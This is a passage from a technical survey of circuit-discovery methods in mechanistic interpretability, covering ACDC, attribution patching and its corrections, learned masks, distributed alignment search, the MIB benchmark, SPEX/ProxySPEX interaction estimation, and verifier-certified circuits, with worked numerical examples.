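In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges on this task, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the Mary and John task, it kept nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. That run used 50 sentences and a coarser set of edges, and took eight minutes on one A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

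ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated the edges of hand-found circuits from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Greater-Than it scored 0.85 with the KL divergence but 0.46 with the task's own measure. In another task, the order in which ACDC visited the edges changed the result. It also missed the heads that make the correct name less likely, unless the threshold was so low that 443 edges remained, including edges to many heads outside the known circuit. Some of those heads may belong in the circuit, since the hand-found circuits are incomplete. Greedy pruning produces something closer to a quasi-minimal circuit than to a minimal one.

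ACDC needs one forward pass per edge per prompt, and it must test the edges in sequence because each decision depends on the earlier ones. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 1,592,881 edges, according to *Query Circuits* (2025). At the GPU speed assumed earlier, ACDC would take nearly two hours on one 100-token prompt and almost four days on 50 such prompts. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds ACDC up with lower-precision arithmetic, found that the original needs too much compute to run even on the larger versions of GPT-2.

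### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Let M be the measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, and treat it as a function of one component's activation, a. Patching changes a to a′. If the change is small, M changes by approximately its slope times the size of the change:

effect = M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

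The gradient ∇M(a) gives the change in M per unit of change in each number in a. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If patching changes a head's output by −1 in one dimension and +0.5 in another, and the gradient is 2 in the first and 1 in the second, the estimated effect is (−1 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = −1.5.

Three passes provide all the values in the formula for every component. A forward pass on the original prompt records each a, and a forward pass on the altered prompt records each a′. A single backward pass from M computes all the gradients, as in training, because the chain rule uses the gradients of later layers to compute those of earlier ones. Each component then needs only one small multiplication.

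A backward pass takes at most about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four, however many components the model has. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to show why exact patching is impractical. A 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each position separately, and exact patching would take a forward pass for each one.

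Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to edges, the connections between components. Because a component's input is a sum, patching an edge changes that input by exactly the change in the source's output. The edge's score is that change multiplied by the gradient at the receiving component's input, so the same three passes are enough to score every edge.

The method still needs pairs of matched prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that such pairs are feasible for templated tasks like the Mary and John sentences but much harder to construct for natural text or multi-step behaviour.

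### Where the estimate fails and how to repair it

One cause of failure is saturation. When a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change to its query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change can still redirect the attention completely. For example, if a head attends to only two tokens, its attention to the first is a sigmoid function of the difference between their scores. At a difference of 8, the attention is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0003. If patching lowers the difference to −2, the attention falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, whereas the linear estimate of the drop is about 0.003.

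Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention pattern exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

A second cause is cancellation. A component can raise the measure directly while lowering it through later components. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. A 10% error in the indirect effect changes −0.90 to −0.99 and the total to 0.01, so the component disappears from the ranking. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. Their method, AtP\*, combines both repairs. Cancellation varies from prompt to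 prompt, so the second repair helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

Integrated gradients, a more general remedy, average the slope over several points on a straight line between the original and altered activations. In the attention example, the average slope is 0.088, and multiplying it by the change of −10 gives the correct drop of 0.88. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, usually moves the input embeddings along the line and scores every edge at each step, so five steps take about five times as much computation as one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, tested a version that scores whole components, using six models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Each run took 86 to 366 seconds with 256 examples. Relevance patching needs only one backward pass, because it replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer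 to layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that it worked well for edges in Llama 3.1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature at the patched component itself was 2 to 66 times smaller and almost uncorrelated with the curvature from the rest of the network. Correcting with this local curvature made the estimates worse than no correction. Their own correction adds the next term of the approximation, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the rate at which the gradient changes with the activation. It takes one additional backward pass per component. When the correction is about as large as the original estimate, that estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign, so researchers can use this comparison to correct only the doubtful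 components.

Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale. This is far more than EAP-IG takes, probably because they integrate along a separate path for each component.

With any of these estimates, a researcher can patch the highest-scoring components exactly and discard those that don't matter. Components that matter but score low are harder to find. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-scoring components to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed, assuming that effects roughly add up.

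A poor ranking can also make a model look harder to explain than it is. EAP-IG results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggested that even 300,000 edges could not reproduce an answer to a given level of faithfulness. Another search procedure in *Query Circuits* reached that level with an average of 5,000 edges.

### Learning which parts to keep

A third approach trains a mask. Each component or edge gets a number α between 0 and 1, and its output becomes a mixture:

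output used = α × normal output + (1 − α) × output on the altered prompt

Gradient descent adjusts the α values while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective rewards preserving the model's behaviour and penalises keeping many parts. Training partly removes many parts at once, so the objective measures their joint effect, which may differ from the sum of their separate scores. After training, the researcher rounds each α to 0 or 1.

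*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) learned masks over edges in CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 GPUs. The method is slower than edge attribution patching on small datasets. Even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges, so they are hard to interpret fully. Mask training can also be unstable and requires tuning the penalty by hand. Finding circuits of several sizes normally requires training several masks.

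*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate penalty by training for all sizes together. Every component has a score. At each step the algorithm draws a random budget k, adds the same constant to all the scores, and passes them through an S-shaped function. It chooses the constant so that the resulting α values add up to k. It then updates the scores to preserve the behaviour within that budget. A researcher can read off a circuit of any size from the final ranking, and each circuit is nested inside the next larger one. Training a separate mask for each size took about 50 times as much computation. Arora and colleagues also prove that, on average, a single training step gives a form of integrated gradients, so further training can be seen as refining a gradient-based ranking.

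### Why redundant parts go missing

More accurate estimates do not help if the effect being estimated is zero. Conmy and colleagues illustrate this with an OR gate, which is the earlier case of two heads that can each supply the answer, written as a formula:

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

Both x and y are normally 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 1 − max(0, 0) = 1, and setting both to 0 gives 1 − max(0, 1) = 0. The table shows each method's result for the two parts.

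| Method | Score for x | Score for y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal, one at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy pruning, x tested first | 0, so it removes x | 1, so it keeps y |
| Integrated gradients, moving x and y together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Attribution patching gives zero, and so does its second-order correction, because the expression inside the maximum is −1, where small changes have no effect. Zero is the correct effect of removing one part, but that effect is the wrong thing to measure here. A learned mask need not keep both parts either, because the output stays at 1 as long as the two α values add up to at least 1. In Conmy and colleagues' experiment, ACDC found one of the two parts, a gradient method found neither, and a mask method found one along with several irrelevant nodes.

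Integrated gradients detect both parts, because the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 1 and 0 for the second half. But two parts that each independently contribute half of the output would get the same scores, so the method can show that x and y matter but not that either can replace the other.

### Searching for a variable named in advance

Distributed alignment search starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses and looks for where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of carrying the one in addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If the carry from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. Researchers then make the corresponding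 patch in the language model and check whether it also outputs 32.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the method learns a rotation of the activation space. It rotates the activations on both prompts, swaps a few of the new coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the model. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method and used it to replace a brute-force search. Researchers initially had to find the right number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learned that number with a mask and applied the method to the language model Alpaca.

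Mueller and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B stores the position of the correct option in multiple-choice science questions. With distributed alignment search, the patched model gave the predicted answer 74% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 69% for a learned selection of ordinary activation dimensions and 55% for sparse autoencoder features. For the carry in addition problems, distributed alignment search reached 65% in Llama's best layer but only 35% in Gemma-2 2B's, where a learned selection of ordinary dimensions reached 43%.

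The method avoids searching through subsets because the researcher specifies in advance what to look for, so it will not reveal a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that optimising directly for a proposed variable can produce a pathological solution that overfits to it.

### The Chinchilla study

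In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tested whether circuit analysis would work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with one and seven billion weights did little or no better than guessing. They studied how Chinchilla converts the right answer into the right letter, but not how it arrives at that answer.

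Lieberum and colleagues began with direct effects, which require no patching. The final logits are a scaled sum of every component's output, so one forward pass is enough to measure how much each component adds to the correct letter's logit. Out of 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. When the researchers patched components individually, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and they could not explain why.

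One group of heads, the "correct letter" heads, attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on questions labelled A to D. They suspected that the three dimensions encoded an item's position in a list, in which case the heads should work equally well with other labels. Further tests showed that this was only partly right. With random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the penalty for giving the right letter a low probability). With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla itself did badly on those questions.

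Nanda, in a post with the same title, wrote that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale" but called the work "a many month manual slog". Most of that effort went into explaining the last stage of one behaviour, and Lieberum and colleagues had only preliminary results on the earlier parts of the circuit.

### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks. They measure the gap in logit difference between a fully ablated network and the full model, and define a circuit's faithfulness as the share of that gap it recovers. They score circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One summary score, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across these sizes, so zero is best. The table gives some of the 2025 results. A dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

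| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
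| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they had to run it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may not reliably predict the effect of removing many.

A method can achieve a near-zero distance without finding a circuit small enough for anyone to study, because the score averages over circuit size on a linear scale. Circuits with at least a tenth of the edges determine 90% of the score, and in Llama-3.1-8B a tenth is about 159,000 edges.

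By September 2026, Arora and colleagues' mask method was first on the benchmark's public leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses a different score, the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so these circuits show the behaviour several times more strongly than the model. This may be because they leave out components that make the right answer less likely. Such a circuit is useful for finding what promotes a behaviour, but it is not a faithful copy of the model. Arora and colleagues criticise the score themselves and add one that measures how often the circuit still favours the right answer, with more weight given to small circuits. Their extension of the benchmark, MIB+, adds eight tasks and scores individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features, but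 only on Llama-3.1-8B.

Recent comparisons have not used larger models than earlier studies did. Mueller and colleagues and Arora and colleagues went up to 8 billion weights, and Zhang and Wang to 9 billion. Kramár and colleagues had already tested attribution patching on a 12-billion-weight model in 2024. Calculating the scores on a larger model takes fairly little compute, and researchers also use the same gradient step on learned features to build attribution graphs. Checking the scores against exact patching takes far more compute as models grow, so Kramár and colleagues ran many of their tests on a single pair of prompts.

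## Finding interactions from a limited number of ablations

Integrated gradients cannot distinguish two interchangeable parts from two that each supply half of an answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart by removing the parts both separately and together, but there are too many groups of parts to test them all this way. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) instead run the model thousands of times, each time with a different combination of many parts removed, and calculate from the outputs which groups interact.

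Most of these experiments remove words or sentences from a prompt, not components from a network, but the same mathematics applies to both. It requires only a list of parts that a researcher can keep or remove and a number that measures the output.

### Writing the output as a sum over groups

Suppose a prompt or network has n parts. Let S be the set of parts the researcher keeps, and f(S) the output with all the others removed. The Fourier transform turns the 2ⁿ values of f into 2ⁿ coefficients, one for every possible group T:

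F(T) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

The sum covers every set S, and |S∩T| is the number of parts in T that S keeps. An output is added if S keeps an even number of the parts in T and subtracted if it keeps an odd number. The coefficients contain all the information in f, because f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all groups T.

For example, suppose a model scores the sentiment of a review containing the words "not" and "bad". The score is 0 with neither word, −1 with only "not", −2 with only "bad" and 1 with both. The coefficient of the pair is (0 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1. The coefficient of "not" is (0 + 1 − 2 − 1) / 4 = −0.5, and that of "bad" is (0 − 1 + 2 − 1) / 4 = 0. The word "bad" lowers the score by 2 without "not" and raises it by 2 with "not", so its average effect is zero. The best model that only adds up single-word effects explains 20% of the variation between the four scores, and the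 pair accounts for the other 80%.

| Parts A and B | Neither kept | Only A | Only B | Both | F(A) | F(B) | F(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Either part supplies the whole answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Each part supplies half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Integrated gradients cannot distinguish the cases in the last two rows. Their single-part coefficients are also identical, but the pair's coefficient is −0.25 if the parts can replace each other and 0 if they contribute separately.

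Many researchers report Shapley or Banzhaf values instead. These come from game theory, where they divide credit among the members of a team. A part's Banzhaf value is the average change in output from adding it, over all combinations of the other parts. It equals −2 times the part's Fourier coefficient. For "not", the changes are −1 and 3, so the value is 1. The Shapley value averages over every order of adding the parts one by one, so the parts' values add up to the difference between the output with all the parts and the output with none.

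Interaction indices extend both values to groups. The Banzhaf index of a pair is how much adding one part changes the effect of adding the other, again averaged over the remaining parts. For "not" and "bad" it is 3 − (−1) = 4, four times the pair's Fourier coefficient. The earlier formula for removing two heads gives −4 instead. All these indices can be computed from the Fourier coefficients, so a method that finds the large coefficients can also give any of them.

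Kang and colleagues considered a more intuitive alternative, the Möbius transform, which gives each group a coefficient that contributes to the output only when all the group's parts are present. But a Möbius coefficient for five parts adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so small errors in them accumulate. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the outputs, so its error stays small.

### Assumptions that make the search small

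Without further assumptions, finding 2ⁿ unknown coefficients takes 2ⁿ runs. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that each of these involves only a few parts (low degree). ProxySPEX also assumes hierarchy, meaning that if a group has a large coefficient, so do smaller groups within it.

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients reproduced the output as well as a much larger set did, both for a sentiment classifier and for a model that matches images with captions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) similarly found that the top 3% to 5% of interactions closely matched a language model's output on every masked version of an input. But a fixed percentage is a small number only when there are few parts. With 10 parts, 3% of all groups is about 31, while with 100 parts it is about 4 × 10²⁸. For these methods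 to work on long inputs, the number of large coefficients has to stay small, not just their share.

Butler and colleagues defined the direct subset rate to measure hierarchy. For each of the k groups with the largest coefficients, they list the subsets that leave out exactly one part and calculate the share of those subsets that are also in the top k. The rate is the average of these shares. Suppose the top four groups are the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three score 1, and {1, 3} scores ½ because {1} is in the top four but {3} is not, so the rate is 7/8. In samples from the sentiment and captioning tasks, the rate was consistently above 80%. Butler and colleagues calculated it from coefficients that SPEX had recovered accurately, so it applies to inputs sparse enough for SPEX to handle.

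A single five-part interaction can produce a high rate even when the smaller groups have no effects of their own. If the output is 1 when all five parts are present and 0 otherwise, all 32 subsets of those parts have Fourier coefficients of the same size, so the interaction looks perfectly hierarchical.

### How SPEX designs its ablations

SPEX fixes all its ablations in advance. In its main setting, it gives every part a random label of eight binary digits and uses the labels to construct 256 patterns of kept and removed parts. It then computes 256 sums, called bins, from the model's outputs on these patterns. Each of the 2ⁿ coefficients contributes to exactly one bin, determined by the labels of the parts in its group. If 100 coefficients are large, about 68 of them will each be the only large one in their bin.

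The value in such a bin gives the size of the coefficient but does not identify its group. To find the group, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of parts switched in every pattern, from kept to removed or from removed to kept. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched parts, so each repetition gives one bit of information about the group.

If the group were a single part out of 1,000, ten questions would identify it, one for each binary digit of the part's number. For larger groups, SPEX takes its questions from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. About 5 × log₂ n questions can identify any group of up to five of the n parts. Other coefficients in the same bin can cause wrong answers, but the code can correct some of these, up to two when the group has three parts.

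SPEX does this with three independent sets of labels. When it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from its bin under each set. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, and SPEX continues until it finds no more.

For an input with 93 to 215 parts, SPEX uses 40 questions plus the original patterns, so it takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. For about 1,000 to 2,000 parts, it takes 43,008 runs. Butler and colleagues give a rough figure of 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five parts among 100. Those 100 parts form about 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods had to consider every group, which limited them to inputs with about 20 parts.

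### How ProxySPEX uses decision trees

ProxySPEX replaces the designed patterns with random ones and the decoding with a standard machine-learning model. It has four steps:

1. Keep or remove each part at random, run the model and record the output. Repeat this for many random patterns.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the pattern. Each tree asks a series of questions of the form "is this part present?", and each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.
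3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keep the largest, typically about 200.
4. Optionally, fit the sizes of those coefficients again to the recorded outputs, if this improves predictions on held-out patterns.

The third step is quick because a tree depends only on the parts it tests. At each split, the algorithm takes a group's coefficients from the "absent" and "present" branches. Half their sum is the group's coefficient in the combined tree, and half their difference is the coefficient of the group plus the part being tested. Suppose a tree first tests for "not" and then for "bad". The coefficient of "bad" is 1 in the branch without "not" and −1 in the branch with it. Half the sum is 0, the coefficient of "bad", and half the difference is 1, the coefficient of the pair.

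Trees need hierarchy because they are built one split at a time. A tree will easily find the pair A and B if splitting on A alone already improves its predictions. If A and B matter only in combination, the first split brings no improvement, so there is no basis for choosing it.

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n parts, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 parts. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Fitting the trees takes time, so the overall speed-up was smaller, about threefold for a small sentiment model and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model.

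### Results on text

Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the share of variation in a model's output that the recovered coefficients explain on 10,000 new random patterns per input. The table compares SPEX with the best additive method, which scores each part separately, and the best method that lists all groups up to a certain size. A dash means there were too many groups to list.

| Task | Parts | Additive | All groups listed | SPEX |
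|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |

Including interactions improves the explanation at every input length, but the explanation becomes less complete on long inputs. For the longest reviews, SPEX found an average of 82 coefficients, which left 29% of the variation unexplained. The unexplained variation may come from many small interactions, or SPEX may have needed more runs to explain it. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive model, averaged across four datasets. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after the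 additive model had stopped.

In one case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar form of the puzzle.

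*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this explanation. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" had little effect, while replacing all four words reduced the error rate to almost zero. This is better evidence than the plausibility of the interaction, because the test changed the prompt in a way that the original ablations did not. Replacing four other words would be a useful comparison, since changing more of any familiar text might also reduce errors.

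### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They studied three layers at a time, or 96 heads, and measured accuracy on 120 questions for 5,000 random combinations of heads. They set the removed heads to zero and scaled up the others in the same layer to compensate. This took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU.

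The 96 heads form 4,560 pairs, so ablating every pair in the intact model would take slightly fewer runs than the random combinations. The random combinations instead measure how groups of any size interact, on average, when about half of the other heads are ablated.

Butler and colleagues then used the coefficients to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, the resulting models were more accurate than models pruned with additive scores or with the best of 5,000 random selections. In layers 1 to 3, heads contributed mostly independently. In later layers, interactions accounted for much more of the variation, especially those between heads in the same layer. Each experiment covered only three neighbouring layers, so it could not detect an interaction between, say, layer 2 and layer 31.

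Some of these interactions may come from using accuracy as the measure. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, and two heads each independently add 2 logits to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both makes it wrong. The heads' effects on the logits simply add up, but when measured by accuracy, the heads look like backups for each other. Accuracy can also miss changes in confidence that don't alter the answer, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out.

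Finding the most important heads may not require modelling interactions. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed random combinations of heads from Llama-3.1-8B and fitted an additive model. Searching all 1,024 heads took 300 evaluations, and zeroing the top five lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 41.1 percentage points. ProxySPEX used 500 evaluations to search 96 heads, and zeroing its top five lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. Butler and colleagues had used ten times as many evaluations for each group of layers, so ProxySPEX might have done better with that many.

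Removing heads in random combinations, rather than one at a time, lets an additive model detect heads that back each other up, because the effect of removing one appears when the other is also removed. The model's scores still cannot show that the heads are interchangeable.

### Newer methods

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced ProxySHAP, which trains boosted trees as ProxySPEX does but calculates interaction indices from them directly. The Fourier calculation in ProxySPEX can grow as 4ᵈ for trees of depth d, which is a problem for deep trees. ProxySHAP's calculation takes time proportional to the size of the tree for each interaction. On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models explained on the tabular datasets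 were themselves boosted trees, which may favour this approach, but the advantage also held for other types of model.

Both methods calculate the interactions of the trees, and the trees may differ from the model. Thies and colleagues examined one possible correction, which estimates the interactions in the difference between the two and adds them to the result. For groups of k among n parts, the random error in this correction can grow as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. Triples among 100 parts would therefore need well over 10,000 runs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 parts. On larger problems, ProxySHAP is more accurate without it, although the result may then stay biased however many runs the researcher adds.

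*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that uses earlier results to choose each ablation. If exactly s Möbius coefficients are non-zero and each involves at most d of the model's n parts, the algorithm finds them all in a number of runs proportional to s × d × log(n/d), which is provably close to the minimum. For 100 interactions of up to five parts among 1,000, the formula gives about 4,000 runs, multiplied by an unspecified constant factor. The guarantee requires all other coefficients to be exactly zero, whereas in a language model, at best, most are close to zero.

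### Limits of scale and of random ablation

Each set of coefficients describes one model on one input, or on one set of questions. Llama 3.2 3B failed the altered trolley problem about as often as GPT-4o mini, but SPEX found different interactions, including one between the words "you haven't yet". To learn how a model handles moral dilemmas in general, a researcher would have to repeat the analysis on many prompts and then find what the results have in common.

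The faithfulness tests go up to about 2,000 parts. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to 50,000 training images, using 300,000 models that other researchers had already trained on different subsets, and presented the strongest interactions as examples. For Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons, ProxySPEX would need 69 million runs (8 × n log₂ n), or about three days on one GPU for a single 100-token prompt. That is feasible, but the trees would have to learn from a table with 3 × 10¹³ entries. The formula also assumes that the number of important interactions grows only in proportion to the number of parts, which may not hold for neurons.

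SPEX fails if too many coefficients are large, because most bins then contain several of them. ProxySPEX can fail even on a sparse function. Butler and colleagues built one from ten random groups of five parts, with no contribution from any smaller group, and the trees performed poorly on it.

A correct list of interactions may still be hard to use. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) graded SPEX, which Yu helped develop, on five levels of evidence, based on its use for questions about several articles. They judged that it partly met three levels and did not address the other two, which concern whether different users would understand the results the same way and whether the results lead to successful new experiments. They also noted that complex interactions between words are hard to interpret.

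Random ablation also creates unusual inputs. With 100 parts, 96% of random patterns keep between 40 and 60 of them, so the model mostly processes text with about half its words missing, or runs with about half its heads switched off. The faithfulness tests use the same kind of pattern, so a high score shows that the coefficients predict the model's behaviour when its input or network is heavily damaged, which may differ from its behaviour when both are intact.

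Large groups of backups are especially easy to miss. Suppose any one of 11 heads can supply an answer, which is the total number of name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. A random pattern removes all 11 only once in 2,048 runs, so the behaviour would fail two or three times in 5,000 runs. Apart from the constant term, none of the interaction's 2,048 Fourier coefficients is larger than 1/2,048, so a method that keeps the 200 largest coefficients would probably discard the interaction.

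## Circuits and performance bounds that come with proofs

A circuit that passes a test on every sampled input can still fail on other inputs, whereas a proof can rule out failures over a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. But proving that a circuit is faithful can take thousands of times longer than testing it on a sample, and the published examples cover networks far smaller than a language model.

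### Certifying a circuit over a region

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a neural network verifier to search for circuits. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a statement about a network's output holds for every input in a region. It works with ranges instead of single values. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y lies between 0.1 and 0.2, a neuron that computes x − y must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the output. The verifier in this study, α,β-CROWN, computes more precise bounds than this simple method and, if they are still too loose, splits the problem into cases.

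Verifiers usually examine one network, but faithfulness is a relation between two, the circuit and the full model. Hadad and colleagues therefore join them into one larger network. The model and a copy of the circuit receive the same image, while the parts missing from the copy stay fixed at zero. The joined network outputs both sets of logits, and the verifier tries to prove that for every image in the region:

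|model's logit for the right class − circuit's logit for the right class| ≤ δ

A similar construction works for patching, where the parts outside the circuit take the activations they have when the model runs on a second image. The second image can vary over a whole region, so the proof covers infinitely many patched values, not just zero or an average.

Hadad and colleagues found circuits by removing parts greedily, as ACDC does with edges, and compared two tests for accepting a removal. The sampled test used three images of the same class, and the certified test required a proof that covered every image close to those three. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, "close" meant that each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and δ was 2. The table shows average results for about 100 circuits per dataset. The last three datasets contain small photographs, traffic signs and runway images.

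| Dataset | Parts in network | Sampled: parts kept | Sampled: seconds | Sampled: robust over region | Certified: parts kept | Certified: seconds | Certified: robust over region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 0.31 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 0.23 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 0.11 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 | 100% |
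| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 | 100% |

The certified circuits score 100% by construction, since the method accepts a removal only with a proof. It is more informative that most sampled circuits failed on tiny changes to the images they came from, and that a few extra parts were enough to prevent this. The failure rate of sampled circuits depends on the test, though. On MNIST, 73% of them were robust when they only had to preserve half of the right class's lead over the runner-up.

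Guarantees over larger input regions need larger circuits. When each MNIST pixel could change by up to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified circuits kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average. The verifier may account for part of this growth, because the method keeps any neuron that the verifier can't prove safe to remove within the time limit. With certified patching on CIFAR-10, the circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they were hardly simpler than the full network.

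These networks are very small. The MNIST model has 10,479 weights, and its layers contain 13, 11 and 10 neurons (34 in total, though Hadad and colleagues give 31). The largest of the four networks has about 273,000 weights, and Llama-3.1-8B is roughly 30,000 times larger. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of weights, but transformers remain a major challenge. Verification is NP-hard for networks like these, so checking even one circuit can take too long. The guarantee also covers only inputs close to three images of digits.

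### Four grades of minimality

A certified circuit may still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using a network with six parts. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and each part computes one value:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

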